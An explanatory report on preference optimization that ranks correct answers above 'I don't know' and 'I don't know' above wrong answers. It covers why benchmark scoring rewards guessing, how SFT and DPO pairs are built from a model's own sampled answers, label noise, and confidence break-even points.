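# Preference optimization that ranks "I don't know" above wrong answers

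## What does it mean to rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, learn to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. When asked a factual question, a model will usually give an answer even if its training did not supply the fact. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. One remedy is to train the model to abstain, which means replying "I don't know" or something equivalent when it lacks the answer. Abstention is different from refusing to help with something dangerous, which is trained separately.

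To train a model this way, researchers need a rule for ranking replies. The usual rule puts a correct answer first, an abstention second and a wrong answer last. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) writes it as an inequality between the scores of three replies to the same question: s(correct) > s(abstain) > s(wrong). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in OpenAI's guidelines for its own models.

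In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The ranking would place "I don't know" above all three answers.

A user might want the date to send a birthday card. If the answer is correct, the card arrives on time. If the answer is "I don't know", the user loses a few seconds and has to search elsewhere. If the answer is the wrong date, "3 July", the user sends the card months off. The user had no reason to check, because nothing about the date showed that it was wrong.

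The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know". A wrong birthday does little more harm than no birthday, but a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry could do far more. The greater that difference in harm, the surer a model should be before it answers. The three categories are also crude. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true and fairly useful reply to the birthday question, but it fits none of them well. Kalai and colleagues call the scheme a "false trichotomy" in their 2025 paper, though they still prefer it to a plain split between right and wrong.

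### Why ordinary training favours a guess

Suppose an exam gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and zero by abstaining, so its expected score is never lower if it guesses. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because some answer must have a positive chance of being right.

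Most of the tests that developers compete on work like this exam. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at best partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect on rankings by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A leaderboard that lists only correct answers would put o4-mini two points ahead, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

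The same scoring can also make an effective fix look harmful. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, their published scores work out to 71% right, 28% wrong and 1% abstained without the check, and 61% right, 9% wrong and 30% abstained with it. The check removed about two thirds of the errors but lowered accuracy by ten points. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a developer comparing versions on accuracy alone would reject the check.

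However, OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They affect models through the choices developers make. Explaining why models guess requires looking at the stages of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern they could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should give false birthdays at least a fifth of the time. Developers rely on the later stages to correct these errors.

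The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce target replies to questions. If every target is an answer, the model isn't trained to abstain. Some targets will also contain facts the model doesn't have, and learning to copy those trains it to state things without a basis. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. The model was fine-tuned on 8,000 trivia questions, all with correct answers, about a quarter of which it was unlikely to have known. It was then tested on 1,000 other questions that it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning. It got 12% of them wrong and abstained on none.

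Then come comparisons. A preference pair consists of one question and two replies, one marked chosen and the other rejected, traditionally by a human rater. Developers can use such pairs in two ways:

- They can train a second model, called a reward model, to give any reply a single score, so that chosen replies score above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then takes over: the main model tries out replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
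- They can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. It adjusts the main model itself so that chosen replies become more probable relative to rejected ones, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model called the reference model.

The model learns the preferences of whoever labelled the pairs. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a fabrication can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. Xu and colleagues add that a reward model trained on judgements of helpfulness has trouble telling true replies from false ones.

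Reinforcement learning can also work without human preferences. For questions with a known answer, a program can check each reply and reward only the correct ones, as in the exam described earlier. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the result on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the model got 40% right and 45% wrong and abstained on 15%. After reinforcement learning that scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, it got 43% right and 57% wrong, and never abstained. Before rounding, correct answers rose by under three points and wrong answers by almost thirteen. SFT on the correct answers did worse, with 29% right and 71% wrong.

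Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, get much of their skill from this kind of reward. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for instance because the question rests on a false premise or a maths problem lacks a number it needs. It compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a firm answer, sometimes after inventing the missing number.

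That 24% is limited evidence because it comes from two pairs of models that are now old, and from questions nobody could answer, whereas the ranking is mostly meant for questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. On questions with known answers, *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A separate test on Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training, links the AbstentionBench result to the reward. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved through SFT and DPO, then dropped after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. So the case against right-or-wrong rewards is stronger than the case against ordinary preference training, which does not always reduce abstention, whatever raters prefer.

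### Teaching abstention by imitation

The first attempts to stop models from guessing used SFT alone. If models guess because their training examples always give an answer, the obvious fix is to add examples that abstain. Choosing which questions should get an abstention is hard because it depends on what the particular model knows.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had the model answer each training question once, then sorted the questions into a certain set and an uncertain set by comparing its answers with the correct ones. In their main version, every target reply contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. A variant replaced the answers in the uncertain set with an expression of uncertainty. Later papers that use R-Tuning as a baseline usually mean something like this variant.

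Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known if the share of correct answers reached a cut-off, called the knowledge threshold. In their simplest version, one correct answer out of ten was enough. They trained the model to respond to known questions with one of its own correct answers and to the rest with a stock apology. A finer version kept all ten samples and replaced only the wrong ones with the apology, so a question the model got right nine times in ten appeared in the training data nine times with an answer and once with an apology.

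With the simple version, Llama-2-Chat declined 48% of the trivia questions it could not get right, but also 10% of those it had answered correctly before. The finer version raised these rates to 68% and 16%. Merely telling the model in the prompt that it was allowed to decline gave rates of 34% and 12.5%.

The second number in each pair measures over-abstention, which is abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly. Imitation does nothing to discourage this, because the model sees only one reply per example and learns to make it more likely. No example shows that abstaining is better than a wrong answer or worse than a right one.

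Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) reported a much worse case in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*. They counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. After SFT on these labels, a small Llama-2-Chat model got only 6% of the test questions wrong, but it declined about 43% of the questions labelled known. Imitation may not be the only cause. More than half the test questions counted as unknown under this strict threshold, and they also found that a model abstains more as the share of "I don't know" labels in its training data grows.

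Preference pairs compare two replies, which imitation training does not do. When the model knows the answer, the correct answer is the chosen reply and "I don't know" is the rejected one. When it doesn't, "I don't know" is chosen and the model's own wrong answer is rejected. Together, these pairs rank correct answers above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above wrong answers. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on such pairs after a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it recovered many of the correct answers it had lost through SFT alone.

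### Counting right, wrong and abstained

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After training on the ranking, it gets 52 right and 18 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly, drops from 60% to 52%. Its coverage, the share of questions it attempts, drops from 100% to 70%. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 60% to 74%, since 52 of 70 attempts were correct. Xu and colleagues call this last figure precision. Zhang and colleagues call it accuracy, so their numbers can't be compared with accuracies computed over all questions.

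Suppose further that 22 of the 30 abstentions fall on questions the model used to get wrong, and 8 on questions it used to get right. The 8 are over-abstentions, and they account for the whole drop in accuracy. The training has eliminated 22 wrong answers but also lost 8 correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which we can't determine by counting replies.

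Many papers nonetheless boil the result down to one score, often under the name "truthfulness", and they do not mean the same thing by it:

- Xu and colleagues add all abstentions to the correct answers: 52 + 30 = 82.
- Wei and colleagues subtract wrong answers from correct ones and, by default, give abstentions no weight: 52 − 18 = 34.
- Cheng and colleagues add only the abstentions on questions labelled unknown. If those are the 40 questions the model first got wrong, the score is 52 + 22 = 74. (That it matches the 74% above is a coincidence.)

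The differences matter most at the extremes, so the table adds a model that abstains on everything.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 60 / 40 / 0 | 52 / 18 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 74% | undefined |
| Correct plus all abstentions | 60 | 82 | 100 |
| Correct minus wrong | 20 | 34 | 0 |
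| Correct plus abstentions on unknown questions | 60 | 74 | 40 |

A model that never answers gets a perfect 100 on the first of the three truthfulness scores. To account for this, Xu and colleagues add a "reliability" score, a weighted average of truthfulness and accuracy that gives accuracy more weight the less often the model answers. The trained model in the example gets 73 for reliability, and the model that never answers gets 0. On the correct-minus-wrong score, any model with more wrong answers than right ones has a negative score and could improve it by never answering. Llama 3.1 8B had a negative score on CRAG before its training.

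Yang and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which is saying what is true. A model that has absorbed a common misconception and repeats it is honest but wrong. The ranking would put that reply last because it is based on factual correctness. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that such cases are rare in general trivia, where a wrong answer is more likely to be something the model made up than a false belief it picked up.

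It is safest to compare papers by their shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When a paper reports accuracy next to its truthfulness score, these shares can often be calculated. An accuracy of 52 and a correct-minus-wrong score of 34 imply 18 wrong answers and hence 30 abstentions. An accuracy of 52 and a score of 82 on the measure that counts all abstentions give the same result. With Cheng and colleagues' measure, 52 and 74 show only that 22 abstentions fell on unknown questions. The other 26 responses could be wrong answers, over-abstentions or a mix of both, unless the paper also reports the number of each.

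## How are the preference pairs built from a model's own answers?

Models differ in which questions they can answer correctly, so two papers from early 2024, one by Cheng and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, build the pairs from the model's own answers. Both methods sample several answers to each training question, count how many are correct, and use the count to decide which replies to compare. They differ in how they handle questions the model answers correctly only some of the time.

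### Two recipes

Cheng and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with reference answers. Their procedure has six steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ.
2. A program marks an answer correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in its text.
3. The question counts as known if the share of correct answers reaches the knowledge threshold, by default 1.0 (all ten).
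4. The model goes through SFT on half of the questions. The target is one of its own correct answers if the question is known and a stock "I don't know" if it isn't.
5. The fine-tuned model answers the other half of the questions, again several times each.
6. Those answers go into pairs: correct over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over wrong for unknown ones.

The round of SFT is needed because the original model almost never abstains. When Cheng and colleagues searched its answers for phrases like "not sure", they found very few. The model has to learn to say "I don't know" before training on pairs can adjust when it says it. Sampling again after SFT means that the replies in the pairs come from the model being trained, although the labels still describe the original model.

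Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this recipe to questions about images, with two small changes. They lowered the threshold to 0.7, and for unknown questions they used the model's most confident wrong answer as the rejected reply. The second change may not matter much. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a study of preference data in general, found that the quality of the chosen replies mainly determines the result and that the quality of the rejected ones matters less. If that holds here, deciding correctly when "I don't know" should be the chosen reply is more important than picking the best wrong answer to reject.

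Xu and colleagues also sample several answers to each question, but they distinguish three cases:

- If every answer is correct, a correct answer beats an abstention.
- If some are correct and some are wrong, a correct answer beats a wrong one.
- If none is correct, an abstention beats a wrong answer.

They picked the replies at random from those available. They applied the rule to 10,000 computer-generated arithmetic questions, with correct answers from a calculator, and to 20,000 questions from TriviaQA. Because they skipped the preliminary SFT, the model often produced no abstention, and in those cases they inserted a ready-made one. They used their pairs to train a reward model, whereas Cheng and colleagues used theirs both for a reward model and for DPO.

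### Three questions through both recipes

Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each. It names Canberra as the capital of Australia all ten times. It says the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the correct year, six times and gives a wrong year, such as 1859, four times. It never gets Adam Kalai's birthday right. The table shows the pair each recipe would build, with the chosen reply first.

| Question | Correct samples | Cheng and colleagues, threshold 1.0 | Xu and colleagues |
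|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 10 of 10 | "Canberra" over "I don't know" | "Canberra" over "I don't know" |
| Opening of the Suez Canal | 6 of 10 | "I don't know" over "1859" | "1869" over "1859" |
| Kalai's birthday | 0 of 10 | "I don't know" over "3 July" | "I don't know" over "3 July" |

The recipes agree on Canberra and the birthday but not on the canal. Cheng and colleagues' rule ranks "I don't know" above "1859", while Xu and colleagues' rule ranks "1869" above "1859". Both pairs are consistent with the overall ranking. Because the first pair omits the correct year, it trains the model to abstain on this question, even though the model would be right more often than not. (With a threshold of 0.5, the question would count as known and the pair would be "1869" over "I don't know".) The second pair omits "I don't know", so the model gets no example of whether to answer when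 it is 60% sure and has to generalise from questions like the other two.

Neither recipe builds pairs that cover the whole ranking for any one question. For the canal question, that would take two pairs, one ranking "1869" above "I don't know" and one ranking "I don't know" above "1859".

In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested several ways to handle the middle questions when training LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about images. Questions it got right more than 80% of the time produced pairs of a correct answer over an abstention, and those it got right less than 20% of the time produced pairs of an abstention over a wrong answer. For the "mixed" questions in between, they tried using only a correct answer over a wrong one, only an abstention over a wrong one, and both pairs with equal weight. They also tried weighting the two pairs by how often the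 model answered the question correctly. For the canal question, "1869" over "1859" would get a weight of 0.6 and "I don't know" over "1859" a weight of 0.4.

The next table gives the results for the smaller version of the model, averaged over four benchmarks that were not used to build the training data.

| Pairs used for mixed questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention over wrong | 50.3% | 20.2% | 29.5% |
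| Correct over wrong | 55.1% | 26.3% | 18.6% |
| Both, equal weight | 52.9% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| Both, weighted by share correct | 52.7% | 21.0% | 26.4% |

Training on pairs that rank abstention above wrong answers gave about six points fewer wrong answers than training on pairs that rank correct answers above wrong ones, but also about five points fewer correct answers. The weighted version gave nearly as few wrong answers as the abstention pairs and lost about half as many correct ones.

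The advantage of weighting is less clear elsewhere in the paper. For the larger model, the weighted pairs beat the equally weighted ones by only 1.3 points on the correct-minus-wrong score. On the 1,000 questions that resembled the training data, the smaller model did nearly as well with correct-over-wrong pairs alone. Even the weighted version never pairs a correct answer with an abstention on a mixed question.

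### Labelling without an answer key

Both recipes need reference answers, which exist for trivia but not for most of what people ask. For questions without them, Xu and colleagues rank responses by how much the samples agree. An answer ranks above an abstention if the most common answer makes up more than half of the samples, and below it if that share is less than half.

Agreement is only a rough guide to correctness. If the model gave "3 July" as Kalai's birthday eight times out of ten, the rule would prefer that answer to "I don't know" even if it was wrong. For the canal question, six samples agree on 1869, so an answer should win, but the rule as written picks that answer at random from all ten. Four times in ten it would pick a wrong year and rank it above "I don't know", which reverses the intended order. The correct year could also end up as the rejected reply if only four samples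 agreed on 1869 and the rest were scattered.

Xu and colleagues report that these pairs are noisier and do not help by themselves. They tested reward models on pairs made from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by checking how often the better reply got the higher score:

- A reward model trained only on general judgements of helpfulness was right 51.6% of the time, barely better than chance.
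- Adding pairs labelled by agreement, made from GSM8K questions, raised this to 53.4%.
- Adding the checked arithmetic pairs instead raised it to 57.9%.
- Adding both raised it to 67.1%.

So agreement labels were a useful supplement to checked ones. Some of that benefit may come from training on the same kind of problem as the test, since the checked pairs contained only bare arithmetic.

Measuring a model's confidence in its wording takes less compute, because it requires only one answer per question. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) measured this confidence as the average log-probability that a model gave to the words of its answer. They then used SFT to teach the model to say "I'm not sure" where the average was lowest and to repeat its own answer elsewhere. For comparison, they ran the same training with labels from an answer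 key. On Llama 3.1 8B, 45% of attempted answers were wrong before training, compared with 16% after training with the confidence labels and 15% with the answer key. The confidence-trained model attempted only 38% of the questions, so it got roughly 32% of all questions right and 6% wrong, and abstained on 62%.

There was no detectable difference between the two kinds of label on any of six models. That doesn't prove the labels are equally good, because the test had only 700 questions and the two versions did not attempt exactly the same share of them. The main weakness was that when the model was sure of a wrong answer, the training target was that same wrong answer.

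The lack of an answer key is a bigger problem for preference pairs than for SFT. When confidence is low, SFT needs only "I don't know" as the target, but a pair also needs a rejected reply, and without a key nobody can tell whether it is wrong.

### Labels borrowed from another model

It would save a lot of sampling if researchers could label a set of questions once and reuse the labels. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7b-chat on labels made from the answers of two other models of similar size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. They used SFT for this test, not preference pairs. Since they report how many abstentions fell on known questions, their results convert fully into the three shares:

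| Source of the labels | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.6% | 6.0% | 65.4% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.4% | 3.3% | 78.3% | 85% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.9% | 1.7% | 89.4% | 84% |

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the model's truthfulness score fell from 74.75 with its own labels to 69.00 with Mistral's and 61.92 with Baichuan's. They conclude that the labels have to come from the model being trained. With Baichuan's labels, the model abstained on about 81% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten, compared with 43% with its own labels.

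The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the borrowed sets contained a lot of "I don't know" labels, which make a model abstain more regardless of their source. A cleaner test would have kept the share of these labels constant.

The last column of the table gives some independent support for their conclusion. If a model abstains on the questions it is least likely to get right, its accuracy on the rest should rise. With Baichuan's labels, the share of questions attempted fell from 35% to 11%, but accuracy on those questions hardly changed. The additional abstentions were therefore not concentrated on the questions the model was least likely to get right, as one would expect if the labels described what a different model knew.

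Xu and colleagues also note that the preference data developers share publicly usually mixes replies from several models, so none of those models can learn the limits of its own knowledge from it.

### How to word the abstention

Cheng and colleagues use one fixed sentence saying that the question is "beyond the scope of my knowledge" and that the model isn't sure of the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025), which builds pairs for models that work from retrieved documents, uses a similar sentence that also mentions the references.

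Using a fixed sentence for abstentions makes them easy to count, because a program can search for it. The sentence is the rejected reply for known questions and the chosen reply for unknown ones. A model that made it more likely for every question, or less likely for every question, would therefore rank many pairs wrong, so the model has to use the question to rank most of them correctly.

But models do not always reproduce the sentence exactly. After DPO, Cheng and colleagues' model sometimes failed to produce it properly, so they added a small amount of ordinary SFT on the chosen replies. On a test about invented entities, the model sometimes rephrased the sentence, so they searched for a shorter part of it to avoid missing those abstentions.

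Xu and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write fifty different refusals and picked one at random whenever the model had none of its own. The variety should make the reward model less likely to learn a particular string of words instead of the general idea of abstaining. But every example they print is about arithmetic and suggests using a calculator, which wouldn't suit a question about a birthday. Because a simple search can't reliably find refusals with varied wording, they used a second copy of Llama 2 to judge whether each reply was a refusal. Neither paper compares one sentence with many while keeping everything else the same, so there is no direct evidence on which works better.

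### How reliable is string matching?

The labels are only as accurate as the check on each answer. String matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, such as "the Big Apple" for "New York". It can also accept a wrong answer that contains the reference, such as "It opened in 1859, ten years before 1869" when the reference is "1869". Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which string matching agreed with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The higher agreement on TriviaQA is one reason they built their training data from it.

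An error rate that is acceptable for grading a test can mislabel many questions when a question counts as known only if the program marks all ten of the model's answers correct. If the program wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, independently each time, about 40% of the questions that the model always gets right would be labeled unknown. Real errors are not independent, because a model tends to repeat the same wording, so the program will reject nearly every correct answer to some questions and none to others.

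Such mistakes can also reverse a pair. If the program marks a correct answer as wrong, that answer can become the rejected reply, with "I don't know" chosen above it.

Wang and colleagues found string matching inadequate for image questions because the model often gave the right answer in different words. They still used string matching first, then had a language model review every answer marked wrong. This review finds correct answers that string matching missed, but it doesn't catch wrong answers that string matching accepted.

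### Noisy labels near the boundary

Even if every answer is graded correctly, ten answers give only a rough estimate of what a model knows. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time will get all ten samples right about 35% of the time, so under Cheng and colleagues' default threshold, the same question could count as known in one run and unknown in the next.

Xu and colleagues' rule is also sensitive to chance, but here a lucky guess removes abstention pairs from the data, whereas an occasional mistake adds them to Cheng and colleagues' data. If a model guesses and is right 10% of the time, it has about a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten samples right. A single correct sample puts the question in the middle case, which includes no abstention.

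An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that this kind of noise is the main obstacle to teaching abstention. They attribute it to lucky guesses and to answers marked wrong because of their formatting. Their method, GeoDe, starts with one answer to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the answer will be correct. The probe learns a boundary between the states that go with right answers and those that go with wrong ones. For new questions, GeoDe measures how far the model's state is from this boundary, keeps the quarter of questions that are farthest away, and labels each one by the side it falls on. It then trains the model on these labeled questions with SFT.

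They measured the result with a score out of 100 that combines how well a model answers questions it knew before training with how well it abstains on the rest. It can't be converted into the three shares. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the scores on TriviaQA were:

| Training questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection, no filter | 75.0 |
| Farthest quarter from the boundary (GeoDe) | 77.6 |
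| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong samples | 76.2 |

The clear cases did make better training data, but the improvement is small. When An and colleagues filtered too strictly, keeping only the clearest 6%, the score dropped to 68.1, which they attributed to a lack of data. Discarding every question on which the ten samples were mixed (the last row of the table) gave almost half of GeoDe's improvement without needing a probe.

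Xu and colleagues already use a rule close to that simpler filter. It keeps abstentions out of the pairs for mixed questions, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat every mixed question as unknown by default. An and colleagues' results are therefore a reason to remove mixed questions from Cheng and colleagues' recipe, or at least to give their abstention pairs less weight, as Wang and colleagues do.

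How much this would help is uncertain, because GeoDe was an SFT experiment and a bad label has different effects in SFT and preference training. If the canal question is wrongly labeled unknown, SFT teaches the model to answer it with "I don't know". A preference pair teaches the model to rank "I don't know" above "1859", and that ranking is still correct because 1859 is the wrong year. The pair doesn't teach the model to prefer "1869", but its ranking is wrong only if the answer check has also failed.

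SFT and DPO can also produce very different results from the same data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained Ministral-8B, a small open model from Mistral, with each method on the same legal data and tested whether the model gave the better of two replies a higher probability. On one test set, it did so 56% of the time before training, 58% after SFT and 92% after DPO. This test favours DPO, which directly trains the gap between the two probabilities, but it shows that the size of an effect under SFT is a poor predictor of its size when training on pairs.

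Labels can also go out of date as the model is trained. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B a short round of SFT on questions it already knew well, then retested it on questions where its chance of being right had been below half. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, its chance of being right rose on 69% of them. On TriviaQA, it rose on 12% to 23%, depending on how many questions were in the SFT. The MMLU figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts even small rises in the probability of the right option.

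Their remedy was to drop unknown questions on which the model was improving, then keep the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent. They wanted to reduce over-abstention, but on TriviaQA the filtered data made the model abstain more. Llama-2-7B-Chat got 41% right and 18% wrong and abstained on 40% when trained on unfiltered data. With the filter, it got 39% right and 13% wrong and abstained on 49%. The filter reduced wrong answers more than correct ones, so it may still be worthwhile.

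Cheng and colleagues label the questions before SFT and build the pairs afterwards, so their method is exposed to this kind of drift. They already sample the fine-tuned model, so they could recount the correct answers then. But the new count would be harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned model abstains on many of the questions.

Research on preference data in general offers alternatives to throwing noisy pairs away. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reverses pairs that appear to be the wrong way round and treats ambiguous ones as ties, on the grounds that a reversed pair still contains useful information. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives uncertain pairs less weight, and tests this on maths problems by swapping the chosen and rejected replies in some of the pairs. With 20% of pairs swapped, ordinary DPO kept 81% of its original win rate against competing replies, and the weighted version kept 89%. With 10% swapped,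 both kept about 96%.

String matching and human judgment give different results on about 10% of TriviaQA answers. These errors are systematic, since a program that doesn't match "the Big Apple" to "New York" will make the same mistake every time the model uses the nickname. DPO may therefore not cope with them as well as it did with random swaps.

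## How sure must a model be before the ranking favours answering?

The model gets the Suez Canal question right six times in ten. Whether it should answer depends on how much better a correct year is than "I don't know" and how much worse a wrong year is, which the ranking alone doesn't specify.

### The break-even point

Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty for an error. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than the zero for abstaining when

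p > L / (1 + L)

The break-even point is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3, and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. At 60% confidence, the Suez Canal question is worth answering under a penalty of 1 (an average of +0.2 points) but not under a penalty of 3 (−0.6 points).

For any three scores C (correct), A (abstain) and W (wrong), the condition is

p > (A − W) / (C − W)

The ranking requires only that C > A > W, so this fraction can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who wants answers at 5% confidence and one who wants them only at 99% can therefore both follow the ranking.

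Adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the fraction, so papers can use different scores that reward the same behaviour. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t), which puts the break-even point at t. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Their 2026 paper mostly uses an equivalent version in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, with 1 − t for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t for a wrong answer.

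| Scoring rule | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answer if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct minus wrong | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty t/(1 − t), t = 0.75 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| Reward t for abstaining, t = 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 − t, 0 and −t, t = 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correct plus all abstentions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last row violates the ranking because an abstention scores as much as a correct answer. Under that rule, answering never scores higher than abstaining, even when the model is certain.

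These formulas use the model's real chance of being right, which may differ from its confidence. If its confidence is 90% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer under a penalty of 3 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

A model that sometimes abstains has a break-even point, even if nobody chose one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates it for Google's open model Gemma 27B. With no threshold in its instructions, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. That break-even point would be right if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points.

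Kalai and colleagues' 2026 data allow a rougher check on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the model got 16% of SimpleQA questions right and 21% wrong, and abstained on 63%. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 22% right and 77% wrong. The extra attempts added about 6 percentage points of correct answers and 56 of wrong ones, so fewer than one in ten was right. For any penalty above about 0.1, abstaining on those questions as a group would have scored higher than answering them.

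### Stating the required confidence

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed putting the scoring rule in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, along with the points for each outcome. Exams have long explained their marking in their instructions to students, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, which penalise wrong answers or have done so in the past, and earlier versions of the American SAT, which also did.

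They give two main reasons for stating the penalty. First, the right penalty depends on the question, the application and the user, so developers are unlikely to agree on one. Second, if a test hides its penalty, no single model can do best at every level, because higher penalties favour models that abstain more often. If the penalty is stated, one model could do best at every level by adjusting when it abstains, an ability they call behavioural calibration.

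But people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. For ordinary use, the model therefore has to learn a default threshold in training.

### The break-even point in preference pairs

Preference pairs contain no scores, but training on them still produces a confidence level at which the model starts to answer. The derivation below is this report's own and starts from equations in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

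They assign each reply an implicit reward. To calculate it, divide the reply's probability under the trained model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm and multiply by β, a setting that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. The difference between two replies' implicit rewards gives the log-odds that the first is the preferred one. (Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% chance, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.)

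Now take one question and pair each of the model's sampled answers with "I don't know". For the Suez Canal, six pairs in ten would prefer the answer and four would prefer the abstention. The derivation needs three assumptions:

- The model can't tell its right answers to the question from its wrong ones, so training makes all of them more or less likely by the same factor.
- Pairs that prefer a correct answer and pairs that prefer an abstention occur in the proportions p and 1 − p.
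- Training fits the pairs exactly, meaning that it reaches the lowest possible loss.

The loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match the data, so the model must predict that answering beats abstaining with probability p. The difference in implicit reward is then log(p/(1 − p)). Dividing by β and rearranging gives

log-odds of answering = reference model's log-odds of answering + (1/β) × log(p / (1 − p))

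If the reference model is equally likely to answer or abstain, its log-odds are zero. The trained model then favours answering whenever p is above 0.5, which is also the correct threshold under a penalty of 1.

The switch is sharp when β is small. With β = 0.1, a common choice and the one Cheng and colleagues used, the formula raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the tenth power. At p = 0.6, odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, so the model answers about 98% of the time. At p = 0.4, it answers about 2% of the time. With β = 1, those rates would be 60% and 40%.

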